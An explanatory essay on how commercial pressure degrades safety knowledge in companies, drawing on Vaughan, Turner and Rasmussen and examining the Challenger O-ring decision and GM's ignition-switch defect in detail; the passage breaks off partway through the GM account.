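# How Commercial Pressure Degrades Safety Knowledge Inside Companies

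## What safety knowledge is and how a firm can lose it

Safety knowledge is what a firm has found out, recorded and understood about how its product or plant could cause harm. It includes test results, accident reports and a maintenance worker's experience of a valve that sticks. Firms that make dangerous things often fail to gather such knowledge, or lose it later. An epistemic failure is a failure to gather, keep, share or correctly interpret knowledge that the firm had or could have had. Accident investigators have described such failures in spaceflight, car making, oil refining and aviation, and researchers now look for them at companies that develop artificial intelligence.

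Commercial pressure, which comes from profit targets, deadlines, contracts or competitors, is one common cause of this loss. Sociologists, engineers and philosophers who have written about how it works disagree mainly about whether people inside the firm know they are letting a danger through or sincerely believe the product is safe.

### Five stages and an invented example

Safety knowledge prevents an accident only if someone looks for the hazard, records it, interprets the record correctly and passes the result to a person with authority, who then acts on it. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from a European association of safety and reliability specialists, divides learning into similar steps, from the first report of an incident to a check that the remedy worked. Under these guidelines, an organisation has learned only if it completes every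 step.

Suppose a company makes electric bicycles whose batteries can catch fire if charged while frozen. Nobody at the company knows this yet. A test engineer plans four weeks of charging trials in a cold chamber, but the launch is three weeks away. The project manager drops the cold trials and keeps the ones at room temperature, so the battery passes every test the company runs.

That winter a mechanic at one of the company's service centres opens a bicycle from a customer's unheated shed and finds a swollen battery. The incident form takes forty minutes to fill in, after hours, and the centre loses its quarterly bonus if it logs a safety incident. The mechanic swaps the battery and writes nothing down. ESReDA lists both bonuses that depend on accident rates and a lack of working time for reporting among the reasons for under-reporting. Managers can then mistake a low number of incident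 reports for evidence that the product is safe.

By February, other service centres have logged six swollen batteries. After a round of cost cuts, the company has one analyst left for all its returns, who spends an hour on each battery and closes the case as "customer misuse" or "bad cell from supplier". Each label is defensible for the individual battery, and only someone who compared all six, along with the outdoor temperatures, would see the pattern. Lack of time is one reason such analyses stop at the immediate cause. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes another, which is that people tend to ignore or explain away information that contradicts what they already believe. In this case, the battery had passed its tests, so people had reason to believe it was safe.

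In March the analyst begins to suspect the cold and writes two pages about it. The product director, who has a sales deadline, reads only a weekly summary with one line per product, where the entry is "battery returns: monitoring". Something similar happened during the last flight of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after insulating foam struck the wing. Choo recounts that staff asked three times for pictures of the damage and the mission's managers cancelled all three requests. The managers did not think foam could threaten the shuttle, the requests had not gone through the proper channels, and taking the pictures might have delayed the schedule.

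Suppose the director does read the two pages. A recall would wipe out the year's profit on the model, and the contract with a retail chain carries a penalty for every week of late delivery. The director orders a better battery for next year's model and does nothing about the bicycles already sold. Strictly speaking, this is no longer an epistemic failure, since the director knows about the problem. But inaction damages the earlier stages the next time. According to ESReDA, workers who see that their reports change nothing start to see the reporting system as a black hole, and report less.

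### The forms of commercial pressure

Different people in the bicycle company face different kinds of pressure. Schedule pressure, the pressure to meet a date, falls hardest on whoever works last before the launch, usually the testers. Production pressure, the pressure to keep output up, falls on the people who run a plant or a service centre. Profit targets reach most employees indirectly, as budgets and staff numbers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), points out that when managers cut staff and keep the same output goals, the remaining employees come under more pressure. Contract terms put a price on each week of delay, so the company knows what caution will cost but not the cost of the accident it might prevent.

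A rival's release is harder to manage than an internal deadline because nobody in the firm controls its date. Personal bonuses create pressure from inside the firm. The mechanic may lose money by filling in the form, even if he cares nothing for the company's share price. Organisations that aren't companies can face commercial pressure too. NASA depended on income from commercial satellites to pay for its shuttle flights, so it needed to fly often.

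Any of these pressures can shift the burden of proof before a launch from those who say the product is safe to those who say it is not. At the bicycle company, the burden shifted when the project manager could drop the cold trials unless somebody showed beforehand that the trials would find a problem. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) treats this shift as a general effect of production pressure, which gradually forces the people arguing for caution to prove their case.

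### Two explanations: calculation and normalization

According to Vaughan, the most widely accepted explanation of corporate wrongdoing is that managers are "amoral calculators" who weigh the profit from breaking a rule against the expected penalty, and break the rule if the profit is greater. The best-known example is an internal Ford memo about the Pinto, a car with a dangerous design flaw. Ford officials compared the cost of a redesign with the cost of the expected deaths, valuing each life at $200,000. They estimated that the redesign would cost far more, and Ford went ahead with production.

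There is little direct evidence that managers usually reason like this. Vaughan cites the criminologist Peter Grabosky, who reviewed 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies and found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Another study followed white-collar offenders for 126 months after prison and found no sign that the sentence had deterred them from reoffending. Some surveys of managers did find a deterrent effect in some situations. These findings don't refute the amoral calculator model, because public bodies have no profits to weigh, and a manager who did make such a calculation would have good reason not to write it down. Vaughan complains that scholars have often assumed the model and seldom tested it.

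Vaughan's alternative, normalization of deviance, comes from a study of the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and it assumes that the people involved were more honest but understood less. Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because no disaster has followed it. It begins when a part behaves in a way that its designers did not predict. Engineers treat this as an increased risk, study it, find a local cause and conclude that the part is still within tolerable limits. They then judge the next anomaly, which may be a little worse, against that conclusion. Damage that comes and goes and grows slowly does not alarm them the way sudden or constant damage would. At the bicycle company, the first swollen battery might cause concern and the tenth might be described as "within the usual range", though nobody ever decided that swollen batteries were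 acceptable.

Other people in the organisation could in principle notice and object. Vaughan attributes their silence to structural secrecy, in which information is lost through division of labour and hierarchy without anyone intending to hide it. Specialists use words that other departments do not understand, and executive summaries leave things out. Rules that send more documents to more people can lead people to read less. Even aggressive reviewers can challenge only what the working group shows them.

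The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Amoral calculator | Normalization of deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs of the people involved | The conduct is wrong or dangerous, but it pays | The risk is acceptable and they are following the rules |
| Likely contents of the files | A weighing of profit against harm, or signs that someone removed it | Open records of the warning signs, each with a reason for accepting it |
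| Effect of heavier penalties | Fewer violations, once the penalty exceeds the gain | Little, because nobody thinks the penalty applies to them; a fine may even add to the financial pressure |
| Effect of dismissing the manager | A warning to the successor, who will weigh the risk of dismissal too | Little, because the successor works under the same goals with the same information |

Vaughan accepts that an organisation's circumstances can also produce amoral calculation, so one firm may contain both amoral calculation and normalized deviance. Even the Pinto memo, which put a price on deaths, could be an example of normalized deviance. Frank Cullen, who had studied the case in depth, told Vaughan that Ford's officials may have been following the norms of their company and industry, and may have seen the decision as simply good business. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to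 test. If such a memo can fit either explanation, documents alone will often not be enough to show which is right, and an investigator will need other evidence of what people believed at the time.

### Failures of foresight and drift

Barry Turner, another sociologist, studied 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government published over eleven years, and concluded that disasters are "failures of foresight". Turner's 1976 article, *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, describes an incubation stage in which warning signs accumulate unnoticed until some event sets off the disaster. Choo lists four situations that Turner found to be common during incubation: people held false assumptions, could not handle the information in a complex situation, missed a breach of the rules because the rules were vague, or were reluctant to fear the worst. Any of these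 can happen without commercial pressure. Often somebody had the relevant information, but the people with the power to act did not have it in time or "in a form which it is possible for them to use" (Turner, quoted in Tombs 1990). Because all 84 reports investigated accidents, they cannot show how often similar signs accumulate without an accident following.

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, puts commercial pressure at the centre of its account of how work becomes unsafe. Rasmussen pictured daily work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, an unbearable workload, and the limit of safe operation. Management pushes people away from economic failure, and people look for ways to save effort. Both forces drive the work towards the limit of safe operation. Backup defences can hide this movement, because neglecting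 one safeguard has no visible effect while another still holds. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, where people in different parts of a shipping company had each tried to be cost-effective in their own area and none could see the combined result. Safety campaigns push work back from the limit, but only for as long as they last. The model is qualitative and gives no figure for how fast a firm drifts or how close to the limit it already is.

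Outsiders may struggle to stop the drift because they depend on the firm for much of what they know. Under delegated certification, a company's employees approve its designs on the regulator's behalf, as some Boeing employees have done for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a product or model before or after release. They now examine some frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Barkett and colleagues argue that the skill needed to evaluate these models comes from building them, so developers pull further ahead of any outside body each year. They argue by analogy with three famous accidents, which they chose because investigators had documented them fully, and they concede that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster.

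### Epistemic vices

Some firms fail in the same way again and again. Philosophers have a term for what may lie behind this: an epistemic vice is a lasting disposition of a person or organisation that obstructs knowledge, such as indifference to the truth. A single lie or a single skipped test is not enough. Meyer and Choo, in *Harming by Deceit* (2023), locate an organisation's dispositions in its culture and its system of control, and so leave aside part of the dispute over whether a firm, as distinct from its staff, can know anything. They take over a list of four vices from the business ethicists Baird and Calvard, which the bicycle company can illustrate:

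- Epistemic malevolence is a disposition to harm others by deceiving them. The company regularly tells buyers about safety tests that it never ran.
- Epistemic insouciance is a casual lack of concern for truth and evidence. The brochures say "all-weather battery", and nobody in marketing has ever asked whether that is so.
- Epistemic hubris is an inflated sense of one's own knowledge, or of one's right not to know. The chief designer never reads the returns file, because a battery of that design cannot fail.
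- Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a source of knowledge, for instance by giving their word too little weight because of their social position. Engineers dismiss the mechanics' warnings because mechanics have no degrees. A second form leaves people without the means to make sense of their own experience or to explain it to others.

As Meyer and Choo use the word, "vice" implies blame, because whoever has the vice is responsible for acquiring or keeping it. This fits poorly with Vaughan's account, in which conscientious people follow every rule and still get it wrong. A new employee who learns from everyone around them that swollen batteries are normal has a false belief, but calling it a vice would be harsh.

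### Not knowing, choosing not to know, and concealing

If a customer's shed burns down, it matters what people at the bicycle company knew. Perhaps nobody knew of the danger, because the cold trials were never run and nobody realized they mattered. Or perhaps the analyst knew but the director did not, so the analyst's knowledge did not help the customer.

Perhaps, though, the project manager dropped the cold trials for fear that a bad result would force a delay. That would be strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to find something out because knowing it would have unwelcome consequences. It resembles the amoral calculator's reasoning, except that the manager weighs the consequences of knowing instead of the consequences of the harm. The law can make the consequences of knowing worse, and ESReDA lists the fear that incident reports will turn up in litigation as a cause of under-reporting.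 Strategic ignorance is hard to prove because an innocent omission leaves the same gap in the test plan as a deliberate one. Only the manager's reasons distinguish the two, and the files may not record them.

The remaining possibility is that people in the firm know of a danger and conceal it. Meyer and Choo examined eighty American cases of corporate misconduct between 2000 and 2020 that had ended in high penalties, and found evidence of epistemic malevolence in 60% of them. They distinguish between firms that "sow doubt" and firms that "exploit trust". Firms sow doubt when outsiders already have the damaging information, as tobacco companies did about research on smoking and cancer. They exploit trust when they control the information themselves, as Volkswagen did when it fitted diesel cars with devices that changed the engine's performance during emissions tests. Exploiting trust was more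 common. This matters for regulators because in those cases no independent researcher has a contrary finding to publish. The 60% figure applies only to cases that ended in high penalties, not to firms in general.

Cases do not always fit one description. The drug company Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999. In 2000 a medical journal published a Merck trial in which patients on Vioxx had four times as many heart attacks or strokes as patients on another painkiller, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. Yet its chief scientist, Edward Scolnick, had told colleagues by e-mail that the cardiovascular risks of Vioxx "are clearly there". Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after a further trial found twice the rate of heart attack or stroke among patients on Vioxx as among those on a placebo. Choo classes the episode as risk denial, in which people receive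 a warning and discount it. The e-mail is strong evidence that someone at Merck knew of the risks, but it does not establish that the managers who put forward the naproxen explanation disbelieved it.

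## Challenger, 1986: how the burden of proof was reversed at Morton Thiokol

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather, and Thiokol's managers had overruled them. The Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* contains testimony from nearly everyone involved.

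### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. The rim of one segment fitted into a channel in the rim of the next, and two rubber O-rings ran around the joint to keep the burning gas in. Putty protected the rings from the heat. In Thiokol's design, gas pressure at ignition pushed the primary ring into the gap and sealed it within a fraction of a second. The secondary ring sat behind it as a backup.

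A test in 1977 showed that under pressure the metal parts bent away from each other instead of towards each other, so the gap widened just when the rings had to fill it. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause serious trouble. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed, and warned in a 1978 memo that a leak could lead to "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to that memo or to another sent a year later, and the joint went into service.

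Money had already influenced the booster's design. NASA picked Thiokol in 1973 mainly because it was the cheapest bidder, although evaluators had ranked it last of four on design and development. A rival, Aerojet, had proposed a booster with a single casing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Rejected Seamless Rocket to Save Money*, the evaluators praised that proposal for avoiding potential joint and seal failures, but Aerojet scored much lower overall.

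### How acceptable damage grew

Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The shuttle returned safely, and nobody mentioned the damage at the top-level review before the next flight.

The designers had never expected gas to damage the rings. When it did so again in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. A ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test. NASA kept flying because of this margin of about five per cent, and the damage now had an official limit.

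In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Soot got past the primary ring in two of the field joints, which crews assemble at the launch site. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected them, said the grease between the rings was black like coal. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely, but called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". Marshall's project office heard this in an 18-page briefing. By the time the analysis reached NASA headquarters, it had shrunk to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

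Then, on a flight in April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal at all and lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The backup ring held, though gas had begun to erode it too. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, imposed a launch constraint, which formally bars flights until someone either solves the problem or justifies flying with it. He then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, arguing that the leak test before the April flight had used too little air pressure to detect a bad ring and that later tests used more. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and these holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. Both Thiokol and NASA knew this and accepted it to get a reliable leak test.

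Some of Thiokol's engineers had stopped accepting the O-ring problem. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to his vice-president that people could die if the seal failure seen in a nozzle joint happened in a field joint. Thiokol set up a task force, but in October one of its members sent his superiors a memo that began "HELP!" and said paperwork and other departments were delaying the work. In December another engineer, Brian Russell, proposed taking the problem off NASA's tracking list, although nobody had fixed it. He later told the commission he did this "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's director of engineering had wanted old items closed. Five days before *Challenger* flew, Marshall staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error, and nobody raised it as an open constraint in the final reviews.

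### The evening of 27 January

That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked them to prepare charts and said this should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

The main conference call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people at three sites. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber is hard, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. The primary ring would move more slowly, and by the time gas got past it, the gap might be too wide for the secondary ring to close. People on the line asked him to quantify this. He could not, though he had been trying to get better data on cold rings since October. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had soot behind a ring, and Boisjoly replied that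 the flight at 53°F had had much more. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the rings colder than 53°F.

Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy answered that nothing in the charts changed the accepted reasoning for flying with this joint. He also had some evidence, including two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test fixture, not a real joint. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

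At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol's people talked among themselves for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. They reasoned that a ring with 0.125 inches cut out of it had sealed in tests, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed.

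Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned the head of the shuttle programme that night about rough seas where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. The launch director later testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known of the 53°F recommendation.

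### Who had to prove what

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. But that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he did not notice the change until days later. Boisjoly described the same change.

Thiokol and NASA had plenty of evidence that night, but it was inconclusive. Even in the fax recommending launch, Thiokol conceded that colder O-rings would take longer to seat. Inconclusive evidence usually meant no launch, but under the rule that Lund and Boisjoly described, it meant launching. Changing the rule was therefore enough to reverse the decision, without any new fact about the joint.

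Each side thought the other was proposing a departure from normal practice, which helps explain why the switch went unnoticed. NASA's written launch criteria set no limit for joint temperature, so Mulloy thought the engineers were inventing a new criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the old ones. People who want a new rule usually have to justify it. The engineers started from the fact that nobody had flown below 53°F.

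Something similar happened the next morning with another contractor. Ice had formed on the launch tower. It turned out to play no part in the accident, but Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure that launching was safe. One of its vice-presidents said that serious damage was probably unlikely but that he "could not prove that it wouldn't happen", and NASA's managers did not take this as an objection. The Rogers Commission criticised Rockwell for being ambiguous, and NASA for apparently requiring a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. Vagueness like Rockwell's can suit a contractor. De Winter and Kosolosky, two philosophers who have studied the shuttle programme, quote a congressional committee's complaint that contractors could "express concern" without ever saying "stop". A contractor that did so would not be responsible for a cancelled flight,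 and if the flight failed, it would be on record as having warned of the danger.

### The flights that nobody plotted

The argument about temperature that evening relied on the flights with damaged rings. Counting only field joints, there were seven, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious trend. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley explain in a 1989 article that people left out the other flights because they felt a flight without damage added no information about the effect of temperature. Cherry's *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching note, reprints this part of the article.

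The table below adds them, covering the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered. It uses the commission's list of damage, which includes erosion, soot that got past an O-ring and signs of heat.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Damage in a field joint | Damage in a field or nozzle joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 66–69°F | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 70–74°F | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 75–81°F | 7 | 1 | 5 |

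All four of the coldest flights had field-joint damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. (The commission gives three of 20, apparently because it counted a flight whose boosters sank.) If the seven damaged flights were distributed at random among the 23, regardless of temperature, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 250.

All four cold flights came after NASA had raised the pressure of the leak test on field joints, a change that could cause damage by itself. But the pattern still holds among the 15 flights since that change, as all four cold flights had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones. It is much weaker when nozzle joints are included, because they were damaged in warm weather too, so an engineer who put every damaged ring on one chart could honestly have been unsure whether cold mattered.

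Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a statistical model to the field-joint data and estimated that the risk of a catastrophic failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at launch. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut the risk to around 2%. Some caution is needed because the model extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight, and the statisticians already knew which variable to look at. But the analysis is simple, and NASA and Thiokol had a year after the 53°F flight to do it.

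If Boisjoly had presented that 13% figure at the meeting, he would have shown that the risk was intolerable by any normal standard. But he still could not have proved that the motor would fail, because the same figure meant that the launch would probably succeed. Better statistics would have helped him a lot under the old burden of proof, but might not have been enough under the new one.

### What Thiokol and NASA had to lose

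NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985, had scheduled 15 for 1986 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that NASA lacked the staff and spare parts for this schedule. Many contract workers at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more. NASA had also committed to launching satellites for waiting customers, and the commission wrote that such commitments "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns".

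The schedule came up once that evening, when, according to McDonald, Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Mulloy did not deny using some of those words, but said he was describing how a 53°F limit would affect the launch calendar. He doubted that anyone in Utah had heard him. When asked about this remark and Hardy's, Mason said they had made little difference to his own thinking and had probably affected the engineers more than the managers.

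Thiokol was NASA's only supplier of these boosters, but that position was not fully secure. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast* reported that the two were negotiating a new contract when *Challenger* flew, and the paper's *Morton Thiokol Faces Stiff Competition* put the order under discussion at 120 boosters. NASA announced in the same month as the accident that it would look for a second supplier, according to *NASA's Procurement of Solid Rocket Booster Motors* (1986), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A Thiokol spokesman disputed that the negotiations had influenced the recommendation.

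The contract also gave Thiokol a reason to be careful. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm to Waive Profit on Shuttle Booster Repairs* reported that it included a $10-million penalty for this kind of failure. Boisjoly had even used the competition to argue for safety, warning in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a rival if Thiokol did not fix the joint. But an accident was only a possibility, while NASA was already expressing its displeasure on the telephone.

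### Conformity or calculation?

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Vaughan explains the decision as normalization of deviance: the managers conformed to the rules and beliefs of their organisations and sincerely thought the launch was safe. She rejects the idea that they knowingly risked lives for the sake of the contract.

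The years before the launch fit Vaughan's account well. People recorded each instance of damage and a reason for accepting it, which would be unexpected in a cover-up. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, described the same process as "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return seemed to justify slightly lower standards.

The last evening fits this account less well. By then Boisjoly and Thompson did not regard the risk as normal, and they told the people making the decision. Structural secrecy did not keep the warning from Thiokol's managers either, because the engineers were in the room with them. At NASA, Reinartz admitted that he himself decided not to tell the next level of management. The commission said it was troubled by Marshall's tendency to contain serious problems instead of passing them on.

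Accounts also differ on how gradual the reversal was. Barkett and colleagues write that production pressure had "progressively reversed the burden of proof" before the launch. The repeated waivers support this view, since each flight went ahead unless somebody produced a new reason to stop. But Lund remembered the change as sudden, saying he had never before had "those kinds of things" come from Marshall.

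None of this shows that the managers made an amoral calculation. The commission inferred a motive from the sequence of events, and its report cites no document or testimony in which anyone weighed the contract against the chance of an explosion. Boisjoly, who had the strongest reason to be angry, testified that management was under a lot of pressure and had made a very tough decision. He disagreed with it but accepted that managers have the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. The managers' own testimony is weaker evidence, because people who approved a fatal launch have a strong reason to say they believed in the decision.

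The most plausible reading lies between the two theories. Lund said that Hardy's reaction made him "ponder" what he had missed. A manager who hears that an important customer is appalled may look for reasons to think the customer is right, find some, and believe them. If Lund did this, the pressure changed how he judged the evidence, and he never had to choose between the contract and the crew's safety.

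The case is limited as evidence about profit because NASA is a public agency with no shareholders. Its pressure to fly came from promises to Congress, the White House and its customers. Thiokol was the only party to the decision about the joint with profits at stake, and the pressure reached it through a single powerful buyer. The accident cost the company less than one might expect. Thiokol gave up $10 million of its fee, but according to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1988), the estimated cost of its booster contract rose from $594 million to $1,367 million after the redesign.

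## General Motors' ignition switch, 2001–2014: a safety defect filed as an inconvenience

Engineers at General Motors (GM) spent years discussing an ignition switch that could shut off a moving car, and most of them considered the problem an annoyance, whereas everyone who argued about the O-rings on the eve of the *Challenger* launch knew that lives were at stake. GM sold cars with this switch from 2002 and knew by 2005 that it turned too easily. It announced a recall only in February 2014, after people had died in crashes in which the airbags did not inflate.

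GM hired the law firm Jenner & Block in March 2014 to find out why the recall had taken so long. The firm's chairman, Anton Valukas, led the inquiry and presented its findings in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). In 2015 GM admitted further facts in a statement included in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

### A switch that turned too easily

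The key in these cars turned between Off, Accessory and Run, and a small plunger and a spring inside the switch held it in Run. GM's specification required a twist of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key from Run to Accessory, roughly what a 300-gram weight exerts when hung five centimetres from the centre of the lock. The plunger was too short to give that much resistance. A test in February 2002 gave a reading as low as 9.5 newton-centimetres, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. A knee, a pothole or a heavy bunch of keys could therefore turn the key while the car was moving.

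When that happened, the engine stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the module that fires the airbags lost power. The switch could therefore cause a crash and also keep the airbags from inflating in it.

In early tests, the supplier had repeatedly marked the switch "Not OK". Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for it, heard that a fix might strain other components, cause delay and raise costs. He replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on, because he did not want to harm the switch's electrical performance or slow production. GM put the switch in the Saturn Ion in 2002 and, on his recommendation, in the Chevrolet Cobalt two years later.

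DeGiorgio knew that the switch was below specification. Some other GM employees understood by 2001 that turning the key out of Run would disable the airbags. The Department of Justice does not describe anyone connecting these two facts in those years.

### How stalling became a matter of convenience

Customers and GM's own test drivers reported stalls almost immediately. After journalists' cars also stalled in 2005, two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a driver's knee could switch it off. GM told the press that this happened "in rare cases", advised drivers to lighten their key rings, and said it did not see a safety concern. One employee, whose car had cut out at 45 mph, disagreed and e-mailed engineers and managers, "I'm thinking big recall" (Jennings and Trautman, *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*).

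GM opened an engineering inquiry in November 2004, the first of six in five years. In March 2005 engineers presented two "Best Solutions" to a review committee, and Valukas notes that neither improved the switch. GM closed the inquiry that month without acting. A stronger switch and a redesigned key had both failed to make "an acceptable business case", because they would take too long, cost too much and not fully fix the problem. The new key would have cost less than a dollar a car. *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (The Truth About Cars, 2014) reports that the better switch GM later adopted cost less than a dollar more than the old one, plus $400,000 for tooling.

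The engineers did not think they were weighing money against lives. GM staff told Valukas both that "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant" and that "cost is everything". These could both be true because each rule applied to a different kind of problem. Engineers were supposed to fix safety problems regardless of cost, but they had classified stalling as a matter of "customer convenience", so the fix had to compete for money with every other improvement to a cheap car.

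The label also affected who heard about the problem. American law requires a carmaker to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety, but sets no such deadline for an inconvenience. In summer 2005, GM staff discussed the stalling at a meeting that could have started a recall, decided it was not a safety concern, and took it no further.

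The Cobalt's performance manager objected at the time because he thought a sudden loss of power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem that GM should fix regardless of cost. He did not persuade the others, so the cost test stayed in place.

Valukas treats the label as an honest error by engineers who did not realise that the switch also controlled the airbags. This view has some support, since NHTSA agreed that stalling was not always a safety defect. But the engineers did not need to know about the airbags to see that losing power in traffic is dangerous. *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014), from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, cites more than 300 safety recalls for stalling and a 1976 case that GM lost, in which the judge called a car that stops running an obvious hazard. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for a separate fault that affected only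 the power steering, which it classed as a safety defect.

GM's first notice to dealers, in February 2005, used the word "stall". The manager who ran product investigations, the group responsible for problems in cars already on the road, had the word left out of the bulletin that replaced it, to avoid attracting the attention of the regulator, NHTSA. He knew that customers would say "stall", and a dealer who searched for that word would not find the bulletin. The bulletin offered an insert that stopped the key ring from sliding along its slot and pulling harder on the key. Only about 430 customers received the insert.

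Commercial pressure may have made it easier for GM employees to believe that the switch defect was an inconvenience rather than a safety problem. Valukas describes extraordinary cost-cutting at GM in the 2000s, with fewer engineers doing more work and parts routinely going to the lowest bidder. He could not tie any specific decision to the cost-cutting, but would not assume that it had left safety unaffected. Jennings and Trautman argue that such pressure works through "diagnosis bias", an unintended tendency to play down risk. This bias would explain how people who sincerely believed that safety came first could repeatedly conclude that the defect was not a safety problem.

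### Two switches with one part number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a switch with a longer plunger for new cars, but GM did nothing for the cars already sold. DeGiorgio ordered that the new switch keep the old part number, against GM's normal practice, so nobody could tell a good switch from a bad one without taking it apart.

This made the later investigation much harder. From 2011 GM's investigators could see that airbags were failing in 2005–2007 Cobalts but not in newer ones, but their records showed no change to the switch. When an investigator asked DeGiorgio in 2012 whether anything relevant had changed, he said no. The old switches had also gone out as spare parts, so in March 2014 GM had to recall another 823,788 cars from later model years because mechanics might have fitted them with defective switches during repairs.

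### The outsiders who got there first

GM had plenty of evidence of its own. After a crash, the Cobalt's airbag module often held a record that the key had been in Accessory or Off. The Ion's module stopped recording when it lost power, so it held no such record. From 2007 a GM engineer kept a list of Cobalt crashes in which airbags had failed. But GM had already closed its investigation of the stalling and was treating the airbag failures as a separate problem. People outside the company, who were trying to explain a single crash, connected the two problems sooner.

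| Date | Who made the connection | What GM did |
|---|---|---|
| February and April 2007 | A police officer, then Indiana University researchers, examining a Wisconsin crash that killed two teenagers. The researchers cited GM's own bulletin on the switch | A GM lawyer forwarded the university's study to safety staff in July 2012 |
| May 2009 | The supplier of the airbag module, which gave a power reading of Off as one of two possible explanations for another fatal crash | Several employees, including a lawyer and an investigator, heard the findings in person; no recall followed |
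| June 2012 | An expert for the plaintiffs in a Virginia crash | GM's engineers had reached the same view that spring; GM still did not start its recall process |
| April 2013 | A lawyer for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in Georgia in 2010. X-rays showed two different plungers | GM hired its own expert, settled the case and announced a recall ten months later |

The last discovery took no special skill. Tim Murphy, who chaired the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), said the family's investigator "simply took two ignition switches apart and compared them".

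NHTSA missed the connection too. It asked GM about Cobalt airbags in 2007 but, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, twice decided that it lacked the data to open a formal investigation. Its system for reporting deaths and injuries had no code for ignition switches, and when GM reported Melton's death, it listed the component as "Unknown".

### Committees without an owner

GM moved slowly even after the evidence had reached the right people. Lawyers worried about the airbag claims arranged a meeting with the product investigators in July 2011, but by March 2012 the investigator assigned to the case had made little progress. That month, a group from GM visited a salvage yard, noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned, and sent someone to a bait and tackle shop for fish-weighing scales to measure the force needed to turn it. The next day an electrical engineer told his boss that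 the switch was probably why the airbags had failed. Better measurements in May supported this.

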